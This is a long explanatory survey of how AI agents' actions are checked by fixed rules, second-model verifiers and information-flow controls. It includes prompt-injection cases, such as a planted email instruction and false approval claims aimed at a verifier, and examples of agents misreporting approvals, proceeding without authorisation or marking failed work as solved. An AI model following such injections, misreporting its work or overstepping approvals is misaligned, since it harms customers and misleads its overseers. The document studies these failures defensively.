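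That is a strong argument for moving the comparison into the surrounding program. The model could return the limit as a separate number, and code could reject the design whenever the load is higher. With errors as small as those Yang and Wang measured, this would catch a beam loaded 10% beyond collapse every time. They did not test such a rule. They propose asking about feasibility before accepting a full answer, and say that someone should measure how much this adds. Either method requires the designer to know which limit to check.

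The comparison in code would have added almost nothing for the newest models on these problems. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks in the main and finer tests, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and raised no false alarms. Another recent model, GPT-6 Luna, rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test but also flagged 18 of the 38 valid designs as unsolvable. A company that relies on the status a model reports therefore has to test each new model on valid designs as well as impossible ones.

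## Should the check be a fixed rule or a second model?

A one-line fixed rule can check whether a beam's load exceeds its limit, but it can't tell whether a customer who replies "fine, I suppose" has agreed to a cancellation. A second language model can judge that reply before the agent cancels anything. A fixed rule is predictable but covers only what its programmers foresaw. A second model can take context into account, but it can also misread it, and an attacker can try to deceive it as well as the agent.

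*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested both kinds of check on 300 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, file deletions and web requests. A list of 50 forbidden text patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. A fuller set of 170 rules missed 5.4% and raised an alarm on 2.3% of the safe ones. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from 2024, was given a short prompt and no rules. It missed 2.3% of the dangerous actions but raised an alarm on 7.5% of the safe ones, and it took over a second per action, compared with about two milliseconds for the rules. The gap between the two sets of rules shows how much a fixed check depends on its author anticipating the dangerous actions. Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, so the rules would probably miss more than 5.4% on tests written by someone else.

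### What a rule-based checker can guarantee

*LeanGuard* intercepts every tool call and tests it against a policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A policy contains three kinds of rule:

- A permit opens a class of actions. If no permit holds, the checker denies the call.
- A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.
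- A forbid blocks an action even if a permit covers it.

Let p₁, p₂, … be the permits that apply to a call, r₁, r₂, … the requirements and f₁, f₂, … the forbids. The checker admits the call exactly when

(p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and E,

where E means that every one of these rules ran without an error. E matters because missing data can look like good news. Suppose a forbid blocks refunds on orders with a fraud flag, and the fraud field is missing from the record. A careless program would find no flag and let the refund through. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and refuses.

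The checker takes its facts from the company's database and its own log of earlier events, so a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. The checker never treats text in a tool's output as evidence. In the paper's main example, an outsider plants an instruction to charge a price difference to a gift card that isn't the customer's. The checker denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on her account. The agent then asks her, and the corrected call goes through.

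Its soundness theorem states that whenever the checker returns "allow", the call satisfies the formula above under a separate, purely logical definition of what the rules mean. The theorem covers every policy and every history, so a bug in the code that evaluates the rules can't let a forbidden call through.

This protects a company only if the database reports the facts correctly, every consequential call passes through the checker, and the policy expresses what the company meant. If the policy's author had forgotten to compare the two email addresses in the Instagram case, the theorem would still have held. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a customer's words into a record of consent. In the experiments, a model performed that step and sometimes got it wrong.

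The experiments used five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks each. Without the checker, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. There may have been more, because nobody could establish afterwards whether the customers had consented. With the checker, the agents made none, as the design guarantees. Task success was 72.7% without the checker and 70.9% with it when denials named the broken rule and gave a hint, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.21). With a bare refusal, success fell to 68.9% (p = 0.007).

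### Why the read-only test blocked so much useful work

The same models also ran on DTap, a collection of ordinary tasks and attacks on agents. In a direct attack, the harmful request comes from the user, and in an indirect one, it is in data the agent reads.

| Result on DTap | No check | *LeanGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect prompt injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
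| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The apparently high rate of false refusals in the last row, meaning legitimate actions that a check blocks, is mostly due to the permissions in the test. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data, but they had no permission to change anything. Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents completed only without the checker, 992 were medical tasks in which the checker refused to register the patient. Another 810 needed some other change, such as a booking or a trade. In 103 the checker stopped because data were missing or it couldn't determine what a tool would do, and in the remaining 13 it never intervened.

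In telecom, where tasks rarely require changes, the agents completed 75.3% of legitimate tasks with the checker and 75.1% without it. The checker reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is the study's best evidence that the checker can stop attacks without keeping agents from completing legitimate tasks.

In travel, finance and law, no direct attack succeeded under the checker, but no legitimate task did either. The missing permissions explain much of both results. A company that lets its agent make bookings would have to grant some of those permissions, and the study didn't measure how many attacks would then succeed.

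In all, 289 attacks still worked, and none of them changed any data. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Air Canada's chatbot also did harm through what it wrote.

### When the answer is in the conversation

A booking call that follows a customer's explicit yes can be identical to one that follows no answer at all. *PolicyGuard* proves that a check seeing only the call must get one of them wrong, because it has to give both the same verdict. LeanGuard addresses this by storing the confirmation as a separate record. PolicyGuard instead gives a second model the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation each time the agent tries to change data. The second model marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing.

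The study compared this with ToolGuard, a system that compiles the airline policy into Python checks. Those checks can query the database but can't read the conversation. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 call for a refusal and 26 for a change to a booking. A task counts as correct in the table only if the agent got it right in all four runs.

| Agent | Check | Refusals correct, of 24 | Changes correct, of 26 | Violations missed | Calls blocked |
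|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | | |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 3 of 15 | 73.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | *PolicyGuard* | 24 | 5 | 0 of 14 | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *PolicyGuard* | 24 | 15 | 1 of 4 | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 11 of 16 | 71.1% |
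| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *PolicyGuard* | 24 | 6 | 1 of 19 | 57.8% |

The compiled checks harmed the best agent most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 13 of the 26 changes reliably without any check and only 5 with ToolGuard. The second model missed fewer violations and blocked fewer calls. The "missed" column is rough because it counts every change that a check let through in a refusal task, even if the call didn't break the policy. Many blocks were correct, since an agent that forgets to ask for confirmation should have to go back and ask. Several of the gains for single agents could be due to chance, though the three together are statistically significant.

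The second model needed to see the conversation to be useful. When it had only the policy and the agent's earlier tool calls, it blocked every change in 104 runs of tasks that required one. A separate verifier also helped more than self-review. Asking GPT 5.4 to review its own calls with the same policy and checklist raised the share of reliably solved tasks by 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for a separate verifier running the same model.

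This result is evidence against compiled checks that lack the right information, but weaker evidence against fixed rules in general. Hong and colleagues used code to request the confirmation, and their airline agents did at least as well with the rules as without them. With *LeanGuard*, which uses stored confirmations and hints, agents completed 71.2% of the airline tasks, compared with 68.8% without a check.

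*PolicyGuard* also tested whether three deceptions could fool the verifier: a user's false claim of a supervisor's approval, a false claim of a completed identity check, and a note of approval planted in the data. Correct refusals fell from 24 to 21, 23 and 22 respectively, compared with between 16 and 18 without a verifier. The verifier held up well, but these were fixed tests, and a real attacker would keep adjusting the story. *PolicyGuard* calls the verifier probabilistic and says that it can't guarantee compliance.

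Models and rules can also catch each other's mistakes. In the *LeanGuard* experiments, a model judge reported violations in 88 runs in which the checker had allowed every call. It flagged 18 activations of phone roaming because it didn't have the trusted record showing that the customer was abroad. Other reports concerned requirements that nobody had coded, such as a ban on transferring customers to staff too early. A few came from faulty records of consent. A company could use a judge like this to review completed cases and find missing rules, without letting it block calls.

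### Limits that a line of code can enforce

A second model has less to offer when the policy is already precise. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, presents a test in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a list of permitted tools would stop none of them. For instance, an agent might be allowed to make transfers, but none over $500. Other policies in the test restrict when an operation can run, limit users to their own records or require a second approver.

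| Arrangement | Violating requests that succeeded | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate guard model, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Separate guard model, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The guard, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, judged the calls that the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, made without having seen the policy. Training more than halved the violations the guard missed but also doubled its false refusals. Three other models, used as guards without this training, let through 10.5% to 16.6% of the violating requests.

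Shang and colleagues used executable checks to help label the data, so the test kept only cases that such a check could decide. They didn't evaluate the checks alongside the guard, and they say that a company with complete checks can use them directly. It should do so, because a trained model that lets one violating request in twelve succeed shouldn't replace code that compares an amount with 500. The guard is useful for policies that nobody has turned into code yet.

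*LeanGuard* compares its own check with ToolSafe, a guard model trained for safety. A forbidden call took effect in 2.0% of runs without any check and 1.6% with ToolSafe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No forbidden calls took effect with LeanGuard, but its own rules defined what was forbidden, so the comparison favours it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A second model that checks for prompt injection has to recognise attacks that the attacker has disguised. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study in which attacks got past more than a dozen defences based on training or detection. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text and then tracks where each piece of data came from, rather than trying to recognise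 attacks.

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the latest emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an outsider's instruction to forward her mail to another address.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a plan to fetch the emails, summarise them and send the result to the manager.
2. Code fetches the emails and stores them in a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name but not its contents.
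3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable.
4. Code checks where the parts of the "send" call came from. The recipient comes from the user's request, so the message goes out.

The planted instruction might distort the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the design doesn't require changing the model, so a company can use it with a model whose inner workings it can't access.

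The tracking is called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version named FIDES, in which all data carry two labels. The first is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the data. If R(x) and R(y) are the permitted readers of two documents, a text z that draws on both gets

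R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Two fixed rules use the labels. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and data may leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same labels to agents that work through a command line.

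Fixed rules make an agent less flexible. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what a tool returns, so it can't plan for a request like "do the tasks due today on my to-do list", which requires reading the list first. FIDES lets the planning model read a variable's contents, but everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so code will block its consequential actions or refer them to a person. FIDES can also limit the second model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may still influence that answer, but can't fit new instructions into one bit.

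With its policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test for prompt injection. Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences can lower task completion by up to 30%. They reduced this loss by showing the planning model the labels and policies, so that it could avoid plans that code would reject. With OpenAI's o3-mini, their agent finished 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

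In *SPA* (2026), the labels reduced success on ordinary tasks more than any other part of the defence. Fixing the plan first, without labels, let only 4 of 949 attacks succeed. Adding labels stopped those four as well, but task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Code rejected many harmless plans because they passed untrusted text to a protected function. Whether stopping those four attacks, all in banking, justifies the 24-percentage-point drop depends on what the attacks could do.

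Blocking every attack on AgentDojo is now weak evidence that a defence works. *APPA* (2026) left the test out because the newest models resist its standard attacks without any defence. On a different test, its system stopped all 720 attacks and completed 64% to 77% of tasks. In control runs with an open policy, agents completed at least 90% of tasks, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. Newer models are still vulnerable to some attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models complied with some, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

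Labels also spread too far. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, a cautious system marks its answer with the restrictions of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) uses a learned method to estimate which inputs influenced an output. On one agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. That may be worthwhile, but it makes the guarantee depend on a learned estimate again.

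None of this protects the airline from dishonest customers. FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user is honest and that outsiders control only some of the data. If a customer invents an illness, her message still counts as trusted because she is the user. The defence also doesn't correct a planning model that misinterprets an honest request.

### A model that can only tighten the verdict

A designer can also keep the rules and add a model that can only make their verdict stricter, as in the Fail-Safe Union pattern. Yang tested this by sending DeepSeek-V3 every action the rules hadn't blocked and keeping the stricter of the two verdicts. After the first 300 actions, Yang ran a second test on 630.

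| Test | Check | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms on safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | Rules | 7 of 129 (5.4%) | 3 of 133 (2.3%) |
| 300 actions | Rules and model | 1 of 129 (0.8%) | 12 of 133 (9.0%) |
| 630 actions | Rules | 22 of 344 (6.4%) | 4 of 188 (2.1%) |
| 630 actions | Rules and model | 1 of 344 (0.3%) | 9 of 188 (4.8%) |

The model caught nearly everything that the rules had missed, but false alarms rose two- to fourfold. Some of these were warnings, which let the action proceed, so the system stopped fewer safe actions than it flagged. Many of the new alarms were for routine but unusual commands, such as copying files to a test server. DeepSeek-V3 had no information about the project's policy or which servers mattered, and Yang suggests that providing it would help. The second test isn't fully independent, because Yang added rules after seeing which actions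 in that test the system had missed.

More than half of the actions in the larger test were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. At the detection and false-alarm rates from that test, adding the model would catch 0.6 more dangerous actions on average and raise about 270 more false alarms. Adding it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action does more than 400 times as much harm as a false alarm.

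Consulting the model less often would reduce the alarms. In a pilot, Yang consulted it only when the rules had already returned a warning or a request for review. This reportedly kept about 80% of the reduction in missed actions, with about 30% of the added false alarms. The second figure is puzzling, because Yang counts any warning on a safe action as a false alarm, so this version shouldn't have added any. It also can't catch a danger that no rule recognises, because the action never reaches the model. For an agent with access to a live database, consulting the model is worth 270 extra alarms if one missed command could delete the database. For an agent that edits files with a recent backup, the rules alone are probably the better choice.

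## How do handoffs between models and rules fail?

A check, whether a fixed rule or a second model, can use only the information it receives. That information arrives through a handoff, the point at which facts or responsibility pass between a model, a rule and a person. A handoff can fail because a model gives a correct rule a wrong fact, or because a requirement is weakened before it reaches a model.

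### Wrong facts in a correct rule

The ownership check that Hong and colleagues built compares the owner of ticket t with the customer number c in the tool call:

owner(t) = c.

The comparison is right, but the model supplies both the ticket t and the customer number c. If it copies the owner's number from the booking into c, the condition becomes owner(t) = owner(t), which is true of every ticket. A customer can then cancel a stranger's trip, and the log will show that the ownership check passed.

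The fix is to take c from the session the server opens when the customer logs in, so the model supplies only t. *LeanGuard* compares each item's owner with the authenticated customer in this way, and in its customer-service runs it stopped 268 calls that acted on something the customer didn't own.

A session establishes who the customer is, but not what she paid with or why she is cancelling. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a shop customer who returns a tablet and wants the $989.70 refunded to her Mastercard. The agent offers this, she agrees, and the agent writes the refund call. But she had paid with a gift card, so the shop's policy doesn't allow a refund to the Mastercard. She had consented and the amount was right, so only the database could show the mistake. A check in code compares the call with a record built from the agent's earlier database look-ups, rejects it and returns the reason.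 The agent then completes the task correctly.

When several agents work in sequence, one wrong value can spread. *Maat* (2026) gives the example of an invented discount that becomes an incorrect invoice. Later agents treat the discount as settled and write increasingly coherent text around it. The formula pⁿ for a process of n steps doesn't describe this well because it assumes independent errors. *Maat* puts a fixed check between consecutive agents, and the check can reject a discount that the contract doesn't allow.

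Checking that a model's output is a permitted value can't catch a wrong value that is also permitted. If a model enters "health" as the refund reason for a customer whose plans have changed, the entry is valid and the refund rule accepts it. If the model misreads 2% of reasons, and the reason decides the outcome in 30% of requests, up to 0.6% of all refund decisions will be wrong, however thoroughly someone has tested the rule.

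### Doubt that disappears in a required field

A handoff can also lose information the model had, as in the case of the customer whose father is ill. Suppose the model gives "health" a probability of 36%, "change of plan" 34% and "other" 30%. It has to fill in one field, so it writes "health". For a customer with flu, it gives "health" 95% and writes the same word. The refund rule receives identical entries and pays both customers.

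Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the same probabilities for an agent choosing a search query. They call it confidence laundering when a shaky decision becomes a tidy entry that later steps trust too much. Let π be the model's probabilities and Φ(π) the entry it writes. If two states π₁ and π₂ produce the same entry, any later check g that receives only the entry must treat them alike:

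Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) implies g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂)).

This argument is sound for any design that passes on a single entry, but neither it nor the main experiment shows how often the lost doubt leads to a wrong decision. The experiment tests whether a later program can tell that an earlier model was unsure. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered each question 20 times with the help of a web search. A question counted as uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. Shi and colleagues then measured how well a predictor could separate uncertain questions from stable ones.

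| What the predictor received | Chance of ranking an uncertain question above a stable one |
|---|---|
| The answer | 61.8% |
| The answer and a numerical score | 66.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 78.5% |
| The answer and the model's internal state | 87.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the answer alone conveyed little of the model's doubt. Passing on the internal state worked best, but many companies can't access the internal state of the models they use. A fixed rule would also need another learned model to interpret that state. Shi and colleagues also report that an uncertainty signal made later models less overconfident, but their detailed results cover detecting doubt, not preventing wrong actions.

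A simpler remedy for a refund rule is to let the model enter "unclear". The model may still write "health" when it should have written "unclear", so Handschuh and colleagues describe a variant in which several models read the same text, or one model reads it several times. The rules accept the answer if the readings agree and otherwise treat it as "unclear".

With the probabilities above, two independent readings would agree only 34% of the time (0.36² + 0.34² + 0.30²) for the message about the father and 90% of the time for the message about flu. Code that passes disagreements to staff would therefore pass on about two-thirds of the doubtful cases and a tenth of the clear ones. This check fails if the readings aren't independent. At temperature zero a model will mostly repeat its first answer, and a model that gives a wrong answer high probability will repeat that answer at any temperature.

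### Requirements that lose their force

In the other direction, code makes a decision and a model has to communicate it. Suppose the rules find a ticket "refundable" and the model tells the customer it is "not refundable". A check that the reply contains the decision word would pass this message, because "not refundable" contains "refundable". Handschuh and colleagues warn of this problem in their own software and advise having the model also put the decision in a separate field, which code can compare exactly with the rules' decision.

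In a read-back check, a separate model extracts the facts from the finished message alone, and rules compare them with the original decision. Across 2,078 instructions in one hackathon entry, a check of this kind cut the share with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%.

Standing requirements have more chances to be lost, because every summary of a long conversation has to preserve them. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) names three ways to lose one. For example, a summary can leave out the requirement "no refund on booking A without a supervisor's approval", soften it to "a supervisor usually approves these", or attach it to booking B. A summary can also make the requirement stricter, which blocks legitimate work but doesn't permit anything forbidden.

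Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how often such losses happen between models. They wrote synthetic office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. Each task contained a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until someone meets it. In one task, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it.

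In each run, a reviewer with all the information first identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff record under one of several conditions, such as writing it as a short summary or as part of a plan. Finally, an executor that saw the record and the task, but not the full policy, chose an action. It was told to treat the record as authoritative and to stop for an explicit blocker but not for caveats alone.

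The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker in every run and nobody granted any approval, so the handoff was the only place where the requirement could weaken. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as having lost its force if the record omitted it, turned it into a caveat, put it off until later or dropped details needed to act on it. These are the main conditions:

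| How the record treated the blocker | Runs | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited an earlier, similar case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised it over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
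| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Passing responsibility for the approval downstream did the most harm. In the vendor summary example, the record still mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. The record would have passed a check that only searched for the word "approval".

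Repeated summarising damaged more records but led to about half as many forbidden actions. So damage to a record doesn't by itself predict what the next agent will do.

The rate of forbidden actions depends heavily on the executor's instructions. An executor that doesn't treat caveats as harmless would probably stop more often. The rate also depends on the model. Across all conditions, 58.3% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in reasoning mode ended in a forbidden action. None of the runs with GPT-5.4-mini did, although 22.7% of their records were damaged. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 took the forbidden action in 17.6% of 68 runs with reasoning switched on and in none with it switched off.

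Newer models may do better. Unlike in real offices, permissions in these tasks never changed and the executor chose from a short list. The test also simulated the several steps of summarising within a single model response. Sun and colleagues found similar losses when they repeated part of the test in two common agent frameworks, but they ran each condition only eight times in each framework.

### Why a safe action can hide a damaged record

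Sun and colleagues then took 64 records, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executors. Without repair, the executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs and recognised the blocker in 6.2%. The repair restored four fields: the stop label, the unmet condition, who can approve, and what to do in the meantime. With those fields restored, the executors took the forbidden action in 0% of runs and recognised the blocker in 99.2%.

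The stop label mattered most. An executor told to ignore caveats needs to know that the unmet condition is not one of them. When the repair restored the other three fields but not the label, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7% of runs still ended in the forbidden action. In a related test with newly written records, adding only the label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%.

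Forbidden actions also fell from 85.2% to 1.6% when the researchers left the records damaged but changed the executor's instructions to include a mild reminder to check for visible authorisation. A test that checked only the final action would have given this system an almost perfect score, even though 95.3% of the records were still damaged.

A damaged record matters as soon as anyone else uses it. Suppose an airline's refund agent reads a note that calls a supervisor's approval a formality, but it has a reminder to check for approval, so it checks and declines to pay. The same note then goes to an agent that issues compensation certificates, which has no such reminder and pays out. An auditor who reads the note later will also misunderstand what the policy required. A company therefore has to test the record separately from the first agent's decision, by comparing its fields with the original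 requirement or by giving it to a different agent to act on.

### Five designs that only look safe

Some handoffs fail because of how people built or tested the surrounding system. Handschuh and colleagues name five such failure patterns, which get through review because each resembles a sound design.

In a Silent Rule Override, code outside the rules changes a model's answer before the rules receive it. Handschuh and colleagues found an example in a comparison system built for a hackathon. One function used a text pattern to change a judge model's "unclear" to "yes" or "no", and recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the judge. The rules then correctly processed an answer that no model had given. If the correction had been a rule, it would have appeared in the explanation of the decision.

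An evaluation is circular when the test comes from the thing being tested. If an airline uses a model to classify reasons for cancelling, and the same model labels the test messages, it can score 100% while misclassifying every message about a sick relative. The problem is milder when a developer writes both the rules and the test cases, as Yang did with the rules for shell commands. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the cases and correct answers beforehand, for instance by planting known errors.

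When a model assesses its own answers, as a Self-Judge does, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it. In the *LeanGuard* experiments, one of the five models under test also judged whether agents had broken the policy, which the paper lists as a limitation. A rule should check whatever it can, and a different model, or at least the same model with a different prompt, should check the rest.

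A Prose Policy exists only as sentences in a prompt. Nobody can run it against test cases or tell from a decision which sentence the model followed. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long written policies, describes an agent that had to get approval for large items in a company's accounts. In its reasoning, the agent treated the wrong person as the Controller and cleared an item on that basis. It then assured the real Controller that every item over $5,000 had documented approval. It had already looked up every fact it needed to decide correctly. The best model in the study failed 63.8% of the tasks.

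A Decorative Check produces a result that nothing depends on. For example, code may record that the quote a model supplied isn't in the customer's message, but the refund goes out anyway. An agent in *HANDBOOK.md* searched for written authorisation from two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead. Opus 5 marked a beam design as solved even though its own code had printed a limit below the beam's load. A reviewer can find decorative checks in code by looking for recorded results that no rule uses.

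### Records, codes and locks

The most direct fix is to replace free text with a typed record, which has named fields that each accept only certain kinds of value. The vendor summary would become "status: blocked", "needs: security approval", "approver: security team" and "meanwhile: request approval". Code can reject a record with an empty field, but it can't reject a paragraph because its wording is too lax. In Sun and colleagues' results, summaries that kept fixed fields led to no forbidden actions. More than a quarter of those records were still damaged, though, so somebody has to check the contents as well.

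*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compared ways of detecting decisions that break a requirement in a preregistered test. On the same runs, a fixed check caught more of these decisions than a model did, by 19.7 percentage points, and raised far fewer false alarms. Lost requirements need a different remedy from altered ones, because a digital signature can reveal that a record changed after an agent signed it, but not that the agent left out a requirement.

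In a later test with planted instructions, the fixed check blocked every unsafe action but also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The attacks came from fixed templates, so the test doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who adapts.

A record also needs separate codes for the kinds of missing answer that Handschuh and colleagues distinguish. In one hackathon entry, an unreadable reply from a model counted as "clean". The refund system could use four codes:

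| Code | Example | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | The model's server didn't answer | Stops and records the reason |
| Malformed | The reply has no "reason" field | Asks the model again, names the fault, and stops after a set number of attempts |
| Unclear | The model can't tell whether the customer or her father is ill | Asks the customer |
| Unknown | The booking record doesn't show whether she has insurance | Looks it up elsewhere or passes the case to staff |

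Actions also need an "unknown" status. Suppose the code sends a refund to the bank and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the system treats the missing reply as a failure and tries again, the customer may get two refunds. *LeanGuard* records each action before it runs. If the outcome is unknown, the record stays in place and the system doesn't repeat the action automatically.

A condition that must stop an action is safest outside the text that models pass to each other. For example, the function that sends documents to vendors can look up the approval in a database and send nothing if there is none. A summary that calls the approval a formality then can't affect whether the document is sent. Sun and colleagues did not test this. In their closest test, the executor saw the result of a permission look-up and took no forbidden action in 128 runs, but the model still decided whether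 to act.

An approval has to name the exact thing it covers. In one example, a summary left out that a ticket's approval wasn't transferable, so the approval carried over to a copy of the ticket. Code that compares ticket numbers would have blocked the copy until the right person approved it.

A rule that blocks an action only when a model flags a problem can still fail. In this study, the reviewer always noticed that the approval was missing, but a reviewer in a real company will sometimes overlook this. A function that sends everything not marked as blocked would then send the summary to the vendor, while one that requires an approval on file would not.

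## What happens when the decision is reserved for a person?

A function that sends nothing without an approval on file can only be as good as the person who approves. Lawmakers reserve decisions similarly, by requiring a person to act before the outcome can take effect. Both safeguards help only if the person does more than confirm what the machine proposes, and decades of experiments suggest that people often don't.

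### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a refund on a cheap ticket would probably not qualify.

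GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to Article 22's limit on automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. In these cases the first decision can be automated, and Article 22 guarantees only an appeal to a person.

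The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* calls processing automated when it happens without human intervention, so fixed rules count too. A bank that moves loan refusals from a language model to ten lines of code is still subject to Article 22. Adding a clerk at the end of the process doesn't necessarily change that. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells automatically calculated scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

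The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) would still let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council settled its position in October, but final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February. For now, the old Article 22 still applies in the EU. Britain has already replaced its own version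 with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, mostly requires human oversight of decisions rather than reserving them for people. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must build them so that people can monitor them, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so moving a decision from a model to code can take it outside the Act.

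Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

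None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but for some products the Commission may limit the Act's oversight requirements where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

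### Denials of care in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves refusals of care, but not approvals, for a person. A health insurer may use software to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. They must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it also applies to fixed rules.

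Software may still approve a request by itself. A program that complies with the law can therefore return "approve" or "send to a physician", but never "deny". The same arrangement suited the airline's refunds, where the strict outcome was a referral to staff.

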